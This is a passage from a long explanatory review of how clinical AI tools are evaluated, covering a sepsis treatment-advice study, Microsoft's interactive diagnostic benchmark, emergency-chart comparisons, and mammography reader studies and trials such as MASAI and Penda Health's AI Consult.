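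Five intensive care specialists, each with 15 to 22 years of experience, set the reference standard. They read the same vignettes as the participants and did not see the AI's advice. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, because the researchers had added some conditional plans, such as giving a little fluid and starting a vasopressor if it didn't work. The panel rated each treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). If the ratings for a treatment differed by more than three points, the panellists discussed it and agreed on a score. Otherwise the researchers used the median. They called the highest-scoring treatment for each patient "optimal", and up to four treatments could tie.

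The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Participants worked through four of the six vignettes and could then do the other two. One randomly selected case came without advice.

| | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
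|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The study does not establish that the AI improved decisions. Showing a single recommendation came closest, but its nine-point advantage over no AI was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). It was significantly better than showing the options to avoid (p = 0.002), which surprised the researchers because they had expected less prescriptive advice to protect doctors from bad recommendations.

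Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that participants did so much better than the advice because they adapted it. When the recommendation was poor, the share of participants who chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid but a different level of vasopressors, rose from 25.5% without AI to 38.8% with it (p = 0.09). These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones. One participant wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

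This explanation is plausible, but it depends on only six cases. Moving towards a poor recommendation helps if the best treatment happens to lie next to it, but could do harm if the best treatment lies in the other direction. To test the explanation, the researchers would need more cases in which the AI was wrong in different ways.

### How panel scoring differs from a known diagnosis

If a biopsy shows cancer, a radiologist who called the scan healthy was wrong, even if every colleague agreed. Panel scoring instead treats the experts' opinion as the correct answer. If all five panellists favoured a harmful treatment, participants who chose it would score well, and an AI that had found a better one would lose marks. Panel scoring can therefore show whether a tool brings doctors' answers closer to expert opinion, but not whether it makes them better than the experts' answers.

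The patient's outcome would not show whether the reader's decision was right either, because each patient received only one treatment at the chosen moment and survival also depended on many other decisions during the stay. A panel at least judges the decision on the information the reader had.

Experts also disagree. In the sepsis study, the panel had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments, and a different panel might have chosen different winners. Researchers can test how much this matters by rescoring the study with each panellist's own ratings.

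The rule for turning ratings into a result can matter as much as the ratings. Suppose a panel gives three treatments scores of 6, 5 and 2, and ten doctors choose among them with and without AI (the numbers are invented):

| | Panel's score | Doctors choosing it without AI | Doctors choosing it with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Treatment B | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Treatment C | 2 | 4 | 0 |
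| **Share choosing the best treatment** | | 50% | 40% |
| **Average score** | | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The AI seems to do harm if only choosing the best treatment counts as success, but it led four doctors to avoid a dangerous choice. The "optimal" treatment in the sepsis study was not always a good one, since for at least one patient it scored only 5 out of 7.

Sivaraman and colleagues had planned before the study to analyse the full seven-point scores, but switched to the share of optimal choices because it is easier to interpret. They report both. The planned analysis gave a result in the same direction but weaker evidence, with a p-value of 0.049 instead of 0.002 for the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid. The 0.049 figure is safer to rely on because they had committed to that analysis in advance.

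### Interactive cases: Microsoft's diagnostic test

Interactive cases make the reader search for some of the information that a vignette supplies. Some studies instead release a case in fixed stages, so the reader still doesn't have to decide what to ask for. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes one in which Rao and colleagues gave 29 standardised cases in stages to 21 language models, and graders scored the answers at each stage. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models did well on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses. A test that scored only the last answer would have missed this difference.

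Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025, into interactive cases. The reports, written to teach doctors, describe difficult patients and include every finding and the final diagnosis. The reader starts with only two or three sentences, for example that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding that antibiotics haven't cured. The reader then decides whether to ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

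A language model called the gatekeeper has the full report and releases a finding only when the reader asks for it. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work", so the reader must order a particular blood test. It doesn't interpret results.

Readers often asked for information that wasn't in the report. At first the gatekeeper replied that it was not available, but that gave readers a clue by showing that the original doctors had not followed that line of enquiry. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper make up a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems. They concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

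The invented findings are a sensible solution, but they mean that some of the information the reader gets did not come from a real patient. The gatekeeper also has access to the diagnosis and answers every clear question. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The gatekeeper confirmed this when Microsoft's AI system asked about it directly, whereas a real patient might have denied it. The system solved the case at an estimated cost of $795.

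Scoring is simpler than in the sepsis study because each case has a known diagnosis, but the reader's wording still has to be judged against it. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, did this on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as correct. The best version of Microsoft's system also ran on o3, which could have biased the scoring in its favour. It probably didn't, because physicians at Microsoft regraded 112 answers and disagreed with o3 on only five, four of which they thought it had scored too low.

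### Why the physicians' scores varied so much

In the 2025 test, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 19.9% accuracy, while the most accurate version of Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, reached 85.5%. That version spent an estimated $7,184 per case, compared with the physicians' $2,963. A cheaper version spent about $2,400 per case and scored 79.9%. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), described the system as more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians.

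Microsoft published a further study in *Science* in October 2026, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time there were results for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. There was also a second set of more typical cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the 2026 figures in this table:

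| | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 19.9% | 85.5% | 4.3 |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| 2026, journal cases, with references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

The AI was well ahead of the physicians in every row. Its score hardly changes from row to row, while theirs more than doubles, so whether it is "four times as accurate" or "1.7 times as accurate" depends mostly on the conditions the physicians worked under.

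The two studies are not a controlled comparison. The underlying AI models changed between them, for instance, so the small drop from 85.5% to 83% does not mean AI got worse. Even within the 2026 study, the emergency cases differed from the journal cases in source as well as difficulty. But the scores fit what one would expect from the session rules and the choice of cases.

The ban on references in 2025 was reasonable because the journal cases are online, and a physician who searched for the symptoms might have found the published answer. Allowing references is more realistic, since doctors look things up and ask colleagues at work, but some of the 36% could then come from finding the case itself. Unpublished cases, like those in the trial by Goh and colleagues, avoid this problem.

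A language model's training data may also include the published cases. Nori and colleagues checked for this by setting aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which had appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older ones, so memorization probably doesn't explain its lead in 2025. Researchers need to repeat this check for newer models, whose training data may include the recent cases.

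The 2025 rules also encouraged speed, because the researchers asked physicians to finish as many cases as they could, although there was no time limit. Physicians completed about 36 each, averaging 11.8 minutes per case, or roughly seven hours in total. Twelve minutes is short for a case that a leading journal chose for its difficulty, and some physicians might have done better with fewer cases and more time.

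Of the 21 physicians in the 2025 study, 17 were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They would normally refer a patient with a suspected rare cancer to a specialist for diagnosis. The 2026 study also left out specialist teams. The results are therefore good evidence that the AI beats a lone generalist on hard cases, but not that it beats the group of doctors who would usually handle them. For a clinic with no specialists nearby, the comparison with a lone generalist may be the right one.

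The journal cases also included no patients who were healthy or had a minor complaint that would pass by itself. A reader who always suspects something rare and orders more tests could do well on these cases but cause a lot of unnecessary worry in an ordinary clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms. The emergency cases are a better guide to common illness. They came from MIMIC-IV-ED, an emergency department database related to MIMIC-IV, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026).

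Physicians can score much higher when the range of diagnoses is narrow. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tested ten physicians and an AI agent called MIRA under the same conditions, on interactive cases rebuilt from MIMIC-IV hospital admissions. The cases covered only eight diagnoses. The physicians were right 78.1% of the time and MIRA 87.8%, a far smaller gap than on the journal cases.

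### Using actual emergency records

Another approach is to leave the record as it is. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston did this for part of a study published in *Science* in April 2026. They gave o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, the charts of 76 emergency patients, according to M3 Global Research. They did not pre-process the records, according to *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*, a blog post by the software company OnPage.

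The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). That is a difference of about nine patients out of 76. Chance could explain much of it, though the larger gaps in Microsoft's tests make an AI advantage more plausible. The model is also two years old, and current models are much more capable.

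Using the original record removes the vignette writer, who knows how the case turned out. The triage nurses and doctors who wrote the notes did not know, but they still decided what to ask and what to write down, so a chart is also a selection of facts, made by people who had met the patient. If a nurse noticed that a man with stomach pain looked grey and sweaty, the model could use that observation only if the nurse wrote it down, because the model did not process images, sounds or nonverbal cues, as TechSpot notes.

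The emergency test and Microsoft's tests also compared AI with physicians and did not test physicians using it, so none of these results measures assisted reading. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 outscored physicians, but physicians gained little from using it. Physicians in the sepsis study did much better than the AI advising them. In both studies, the AI's own score was a poor predictor of the score of a doctor using it.

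Much of this evidence also comes from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, whose records are in MIMIC-IV and its emergency database. The sepsis vignettes, the MIRA cases, Microsoft's emergency cases and the Harvard charts all describe patients treated there. Doctors elsewhere may write shorter notes, order fewer tests or see different diseases, so cases rebuilt from their records could be harder for both the physicians and the AI.

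## Whether readers perform the same in a test as in the clinic

Even a well-made set of cases is of limited use if clinicians read it differently than they read cases at work. The most direct check is to have clinicians reread cases they once read at work and compare the two readings.

How closely readers' performance in a test needs to match their performance in the clinic depends on what the researchers want to conclude. Suppose one radiologist finds 80% of the cancers in a test, another finds 70%, and both find ten points more with an AI tool. The researchers might conclude that the first radiologist finds 80% of cancers at work, that the first is better than the second, or that the tool would add ten points in the clinic. Any of these conclusions could be right while the others are wrong. For example, if everyone reads more carefully in a test, the first radiologist finds fewer than 80%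 of cancers at work but may still be better than the second.

### Why most of the evidence comes from breast screening

Comparing readers' performance in a test with their performance in the clinic requires the original images, the clinician's original decision and the patient's true condition. Breast screening programmes usually have all three, and the decision is simply whether to recall the woman for more tests. Where two people read each mammogram independently, the records also include many of the cancers that one of them missed.

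Screening programmes also have a practical interest in this question because they want to identify radiologists who need more training, and clinical records can take several years to provide enough data, according to *Look how far we have come*. An Australian radiologist has to read at least 2,000 mammograms a year. At seven cancers per 1,000 women, 2,000 mammograms would include 14 cancers. If the radiologist found 11 of them, or 79%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 92% (calculated here).

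Programmes use test sets. In the Australian scheme, BREAST, a set has 60 mammograms, about 20 of them with cancer. Radiologists generally need about two hours to complete a set (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022, *Radiologist Self-training*).

Clinical records are not a perfect measure of reader performance either. A cancer that both readers missed may not be found until the next screening round, so nobody knows at first which normal-looking mammograms were really normal. Programmes often use the recall rate in place of specificity, but Soh, Lee and colleagues warn in *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science* that it is not always an accurate substitute.

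### Better in the clinic: the "laboratory effect"

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues gave nine experienced radiologists mammograms to read. Each radiologist had already read some of them in the clinic, and none of the nine had read the others. Both sets of mammograms contained more abnormal cases than a clinic would see. The researchers compared the radiologists' recall decisions with the original clinical ones.

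On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and their performance varied less from one to another there (p < 0.01). This matters for AI studies because a tool often helps weaker readers most. If some radiologists are weak only in the laboratory, the tool will appear to help more than it would in the clinic.

But as Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography*, the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots, in the clinic but not in the laboratory. The study therefore partly compares assisted with unassisted reading, and cannot show how much of the difference came from the setting.

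### Better in the test: ten Australian readers

Soh and colleagues tried to keep the information the same. They recruited ten expert screen readers in New South Wales, with a median of 19 years' experience, and made a separate set of 200 mammograms for each from that person's work over the previous five years. The plan for each set was:

| Original clinical decision | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| Cancer, recalled | 10 |
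| Cancer, missed by this reader but found by others | 10 |
| No cancer, recalled | 20 |
| No cancer, not recalled | 160 |

Five readers took the test once in their own clinic and once in a laboratory set up to resemble it, at least four months apart. Both times they could see the women's earlier mammograms. The other five took it once, in the laboratory and without earlier mammograms. A separate group of five read one of the sets twice in the laboratory, to show how consistent readers are when conditions stay the same.

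The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. For two sets of readings it is roughly:

W = (1 + rank correlation) ÷ 2

Unrelated readings would therefore score about 0.5, not zero, which makes the published figures look closer to perfect agreement than they are. The last column converts the figures.

| Readings compared | W | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision and test in own clinic | 0.72 | 0.44 |
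| Clinical decision and test in laboratory | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Clinical decision and test in laboratory, no earlier mammograms | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Two identical tests | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Readers' results in the test agreed only moderately with their results in the clinic, but their results on two identical tests also agreed only moderately. Much of the mismatch therefore probably comes from readers' ordinary inconsistency rather than from the test. The room in which they read the cases made almost no difference.

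Soh and colleagues conclude that tests should include earlier mammograms. This is sensible, but their own evidence is weak because the readers who had earlier mammograms were different people from those who did not. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that past studies mostly found higher specificity when radiologists had the earlier mammograms, and no change in sensitivity. The effect on overall accuracy is less clear. In the review *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?*, four of the five studies that compared AUCs found no difference.

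Contrary to the "laboratory effect", the readers tended to do better in the test than they had at work. Soh and colleagues scored each breast separately, using a measure similar to the AUC. This measure improved significantly for two of the five readers tested in their own clinics, one of the same five when tested in the laboratory, and one of the five tested without earlier mammograms. It did not worsen significantly for any reader. Sensitivity also tended to be higher in the test, though not significantly, and specificity changed little.

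### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

Gur's radiologists had software in the clinic that they didn't have in the test, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Soh and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier study by Rutter and Taplin, whose readers had ultrasound and magnified images in the clinic but not in the test. Gur's study and Rutter and Taplin's both found higher sensitivity in the clinic.

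The choice of cases in the Australian study probably matters too. Each set was meant to contain ten cancers that the reader had found and ten that the reader had missed, so the clinical sensitivity was 50% by design, though it was slightly higher in five sets because the researchers could not find enough missed cancers. These expert readers' usual sensitivity was almost certainly much better than that, so one would expect them to improve on a second reading even if they read in the same way.

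Suppose a reader sees 100 cancers at work. Fifty are easy, and the reader has a 95% chance of finding each one. The other 50 are hard, with a 65% chance. The reader finds about 80 in total. The researchers then randomly choose ten of the cancers the reader found and ten the reader missed, and the reader looks at them again with exactly the same skill:

| | Found at work | Chance of finding each one in the test | Expected number found in the test |
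|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cancers found at work | 10 | 83% | 8.3 |
| Ten cancers missed at work | 0 | 69% | 6.9 |
| **Sensitivity** | **50%** | | **76%** |

The reader's sensitivity seems to rise by 26 points in the test, but the reader is no better than before. The apparent gain is regression to the mean, because the reader missed some of the cancers through bad luck, such as a moment's distraction, that usually doesn't recur.

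Selection can also make a reader's performance look worse in a test than in the clinic. If the researchers had chosen only cancers that the reader had found in the clinic, the reader's sensitivity would have been 100% in the clinic and 83% in the test.

One of the Australian results fits this explanation. One set had the full ten found and ten missed cancers, so its original reader had a clinical sensitivity of 50%. Five other readers read this set twice, with a median sensitivity of 70% both times. An expert would therefore normally find more than half of these cancers.

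Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing cancers without looking at the clinician's original decision. They can also correct for it afterwards by weighting the cancers by how often the reader found and missed them at work. In the example, 0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 69% gives 80%, the reader's true sensitivity.

Readers may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. Soh and colleagues suggest that the readers were more cautious about recalling women in the clinic, where the national targets are recall rates below 10% at a first screening and 5% at later ones. They note that specificity should then have fallen in the test, but it didn't. However, regression to the mean could have hidden a fall, because about 11% of the healthy women in each set had been recalled, above those targets. Specificity should therefore have risen on a second reading if the readers had behaved the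 same way. If they were more suspicious in the test, perhaps because cancer was so common in it, that could have cancelled out the rise.

Because there are so many possible explanations, neither study provides a way to convert a test score into a clinical one. The same readers might do better or worse in a test depending on which cases the researchers choose and what information they leave out.

### Do the best readers in a test do best at work?

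A test could rank readers correctly even if all its scores were too high or too low. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues examined this with 83 radiologists in the United States in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* (2017). Each radiologist read one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 read a fifth set later. The researchers compared the results with the radiologists' own records from ordinary screening.

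| | Ordinary screening | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 87% | 69% |
| Average specificity | 91% | 74% |

The low test scores probably came mostly from the choice of cases and the scoring, so these gaps don't show that the radiologists read worse in the test. The test mammograms were harder than usual, and the researchers scored the readings by whether a panel of experts would have recalled the woman, not by whether she had cancer. They also compared the test readings with the clinical readings of the same mammograms, most of which were by other radiologists, and scored both by whether the woman had cancer. Sensitivity was 73–83% in the clinic and 72–83% in the tests, while specificity was 47–62% in the clinic and 62–69% in the tests.

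The test also ranked radiologists poorly. The rank correlation between test and clinic was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. It was higher for the two sets with only 15 cancers, a third of them subtle, at 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity. The higher correlation is plausible, because an obvious cancer that everyone finds doesn't help distinguish better readers from worse ones. But 0.46 was the highest result among several groupings of the test sets, and its confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 0.69.

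Random error could explain much of the weak correlation for sensitivity. The clinical records averaged only 26 cancers per radiologist. If radiologists' true sensitivities had a standard deviation of seven percentage points, and they ranked in the same order in the test and the clinic, the observed correlation would be only about 0.46 with 26 cancers in the clinic and 30 in the test (calculated here). An observed correlation of 0.15 might therefore reflect a true one of about 0.3.

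This explanation works less well for specificity. The clinical figures came from thousands of healthy women per radiologist, and most of the mammograms in each test were from healthy women too. Test specificity ranged from 30% to 97%, a far wider range than chance would produce. It seems that the radiologists who recalled many healthy women in the test were often not the ones who did so at work.

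Smaller studies found somewhat stronger correlations, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, but only for some measures. According to Miglioretti and colleagues, Rutter and Taplin found a correlation for specificity but not sensitivity, while a later study by Soh's team found the opposite. Overall, test results are probably related to how well someone reads in the clinic, but not closely enough to rank individuals with confidence.

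A test may be more useful for identifying readers at the extremes. *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, by Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, describes a deliberately difficult set given to 110 readers from six countries. Individual readers found between 0% and 100% of the cancers. It seems right to treat a very low score as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of poor clinical work, as the researchers recommend.

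### Do test scores predict who will improve?

Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, linked the BREAST scores of 41 readers in New South Wales to their screening records. They compared each reader's cancer detection rate in the two years before the test year with the rate in the two years after it.

Readers with higher sensitivity in the test tended to improve more afterwards (correlation 0.69), as did those with lower specificity (−0.53). AUC was almost uncorrelated with improvement (0.07). This suggests that the test reflected how willing readers were to recall women rather than how well they could tell cancers from healthy breasts. The analysis did not include recall rates, so the extra cancers detected may have come with more false alarms.

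Regression to the mean is a problem here as well:

| | Cancers found per 10,000 women, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 28 readers who improved | 52.7 | 62.4 |
| 13 readers who got worse | 61.8 | 54.8 |

The two groups almost swapped places, as one would expect if luck had played a large part. A typical reader in the study read about 7,600 mammograms in two years and found about 42 cancers. For such a reader, chance alone would give the change in detection rate between the two periods a standard deviation of about 12 per 10,000 (calculated here), which is more than either group's change in the table. Luck in the screening records alone would not explain the correlations with test scores, so there may be a real effect. But any such effect concerns changes in detection, and a reader can improve a lot and still be worse than most colleagues.

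### Does it matter where readers take the test?

Lewis and colleagues compared 325 readings of BREAST test sets at conference workshops with 237 at radiologists' workplaces. This comparison can show whether the surroundings affect scores, but not how well test results match clinical work, because the readings in both settings were tests.

Radiologists' overall performance did not differ significantly between workshops and their workplaces, but two groups showed opposite patterns. Those who worked for the national screening programme had a sensitivity of 85% at workshops and 78% at their workplaces. Other radiologists had about the same sensitivity in both places, but their specificity was 73% at workshops and 79% at their workplaces.

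The setting may not have caused these differences, because the radiologists chose where to take the test. Lewis and colleagues suggest that screening radiologists who attend conferences may be unusually interested in their own training. Only 13 screening radiologists took tests in both places, and their results did not differ significantly, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. An AI study should therefore have readers do assisted and unassisted reading in the same place.

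### What a comparison with AI needs

Most AI reader studies don't need to predict anyone's exact accuracy or rank. They need the difference between assisted and unassisted reading to be about the same in the test as it would be at work. This is true if the test changes both by the same amount:

gain in test − gain at work = effect of the test on assisted reading − effect of the test on unassisted reading

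Here is an example with invented sensitivities:

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At work | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Test that helps both conditions equally | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| Test that mainly makes readers search harder without AI | 85% | 88% | 3 points |

In the second row, the test overstates everyone's sensitivity but measures the benefit of AI correctly. In the third, sensitivity with AI is the same, but most of the benefit has disappeared. A test could also overstate the benefit, for instance if readers checked the AI's suggestions more carefully in the test than on a busy day in the clinic.

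The evidence from mammography therefore does not settle whether comparisons of readers with and without AI carry over to the clinic. Gur, Soh and Miglioretti and their colleagues measured how performance changed between settings, but not whether it changed equally with and without a tool. Their results do show that a test can change performance enough to affect the comparison if the change is unequal.

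Missing information is one likely cause of an unequal change. For example, if the radiologists in the Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had been able to see earlier mammograms, they might have raised fewer false alarms without the AI, leaving fewer for it to prevent.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnoses. The AI predictions did not improve them on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Confident predictions improved diagnoses, and uncertain ones made them worse. The algorithm dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate radiologists would be with a current tool.

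This design is a good way to test whether a particular piece of missing information changes the benefit of AI. The radiologists also worked remotely, as many do in their jobs, through an interface like their usual one. But they knew they were in an experiment, and the researchers did not measure how much the AI helped the same radiologists with their own patients.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the same readers' gain from the same tool both in a test and at work. Yet much of the evidence for AI depends on the gains being similar. In the review of lung nodule detection mentioned earlier, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, every study had the same readers interpret the same cases with and without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the gap between study conditions and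 real use is often large, and recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of tool, task and users.

Nobody has done this study, perhaps because it would have to be very large. In breast screening, randomly assigning 200,000 women to reading with or without AI would give about 700 cancers in each group. If sensitivity were about 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in sensitivity would still extend four percentage points either side of the estimate.

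A cheaper approach would be to adapt the experiment by Evans and colleagues, who slipped 100 old mammograms into radiologists' normal work. Researchers could show the AI's output on a random half of such cases, then have the same radiologists read a similar set in a laboratory, again with AI on half. This would require far fewer women than a trial, and the radiologists would not know which clinic cases were part of the test.

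## From better readings in a session to better patient care

Suppose a reader study is sound, and clinicians really did read its cases more accurately with an AI tool. To conclude that the tool would help patients, one also has to accept four premises:

1. The gain holds on full, ordinary cases.
2. Clinicians use the tool at work as they did in the session.
3. Changed readings change treatment.
4. Changed treatment helps patients.

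The benefit can shrink at every step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool corrects 100 of every 1,000 readings in a session. If 60% of that gain remains on ordinary cases, the tool corrects 60. If clinicians at work get three-quarters of that gain, it corrects 45. If a third of those corrections change treatment and a fifth of those changes help, three patients in 1,000 benefit. That could still be well worth having, but the 100 corrections in the session would be a poor guide to how many patients benefit.

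### Computer-aided detection: a gain that disappeared in practice

The first premise, that readers who do better in a study session will also do better in practice, is doubtful because test cases usually contain less material than real ones and more often show disease. Researchers can reweight their results to reflect how common disease is in practice, and a tool might even help more on a full case. But the history of computer-aided detection in mammography shows why researchers still need to check whether the improvement carries over to practice.

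The FDA approved this older spot-marking software in 1998. Radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for its use in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. The early laboratory studies in its favour tested the algorithm more than they tested radiologists using it. They mostly measured whether the software marked known cancers on selected mammograms, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

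Some reader studies also seemed to support the software. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found after a negative screening result.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 32.2% | 42.1% |
| Women without cancer recalled | 16.9% | 23.9% |

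Sensitivity rose sharply, but the radiologists also raised many more false alarms. Under the bell-curve model applied earlier to the Norwegian readings, the distance between cancers and healthy cases went from 0.49 to 0.51 standard deviations (calculated here). The radiologists were hardly any better at telling the two apart, and had mainly become more willing to recall women. Anyone who compared the two rows could have seen this before the software reached a clinic.

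Much the same thing happened in practice. In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton found that the software did not improve accuracy at the sites using it, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. At the seven facilities that adopted it, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, while the cancer detection rate stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms. But AuntMinnie reports that a study by Gromet the following year found that the software raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls.

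Lehman and colleagues then examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it doesn't explain the result. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% against 89.6%), though the researchers advise caution about this subgroup. The study was not randomized, so differences between clinics could have hidden a small benefit, though probably not a large one.

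False marks are probably part of the explanation. Lehman and colleagues estimated, optimistically, that the software would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. In the reader study, it made 340 marks and picked out 16 cancers, or one for every 21 marks. Radiologists in that session therefore had far more reason to take a mark seriously than radiologists in a screening clinic.

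The software did better as a replacement for a second radiologist. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial with 31,057 women, one reader using the software found about as many cancers as two readers without it, but recalled slightly more women.

### MASAI: a gain that held

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that tested a modern AI system on ordinary screening patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks on suspicious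 areas.

The counts in this table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Interval cancers are cancers found after a negative screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
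| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers, with a negligible increase in false alarms, and had 44% less reading to do. This is much better evidence for the first two premises than any reader study can give, because the patients were ordinary screening patients and the radiologists were doing their normal clinical work.

MASAI differed from the earlier experience in both the tool and its use. The developers had trained and tested the AI on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The older software usually just added marks to a mammogram, but the AI in MASAI was also used to select which mammograms a second radiologist would read. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from this selection. Separating the two would have required another group of women whose radiologists saw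 the scores but no marks.

MASAI's result may not apply everywhere, because the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. England began a larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

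### Penda Health: getting clinicians to use the tool

In a session, researchers have just trained the readers, the software is working, and somebody is watching. In routine care, advice can arrive too late, or a busy clinician can dismiss it. The experience of Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, suggests that better design and more training can fix these problems, but that doing so takes a lot of work.

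Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o during the visit. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert opens a window the clinician has to acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians in each clinic to get the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits.

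| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% |

The percentages of visits are approximate, calculated here from the published reductions, which cover the main study period of March and April 2025.

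All four reductions were statistically significant. But the physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI wrote longer ones (a median of about 600 characters against 490 by the end). Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better record-keeping. The physicians also agreed with one another only a little more than they would have by chance. Because they didn't know which clinicians had used the AI, their disagreement probably made the difference between the groups harder to detect rather than creating it. Penda and OpenAI staff ran the study and OpenAI paid for it, which is another reason for an independent trial.

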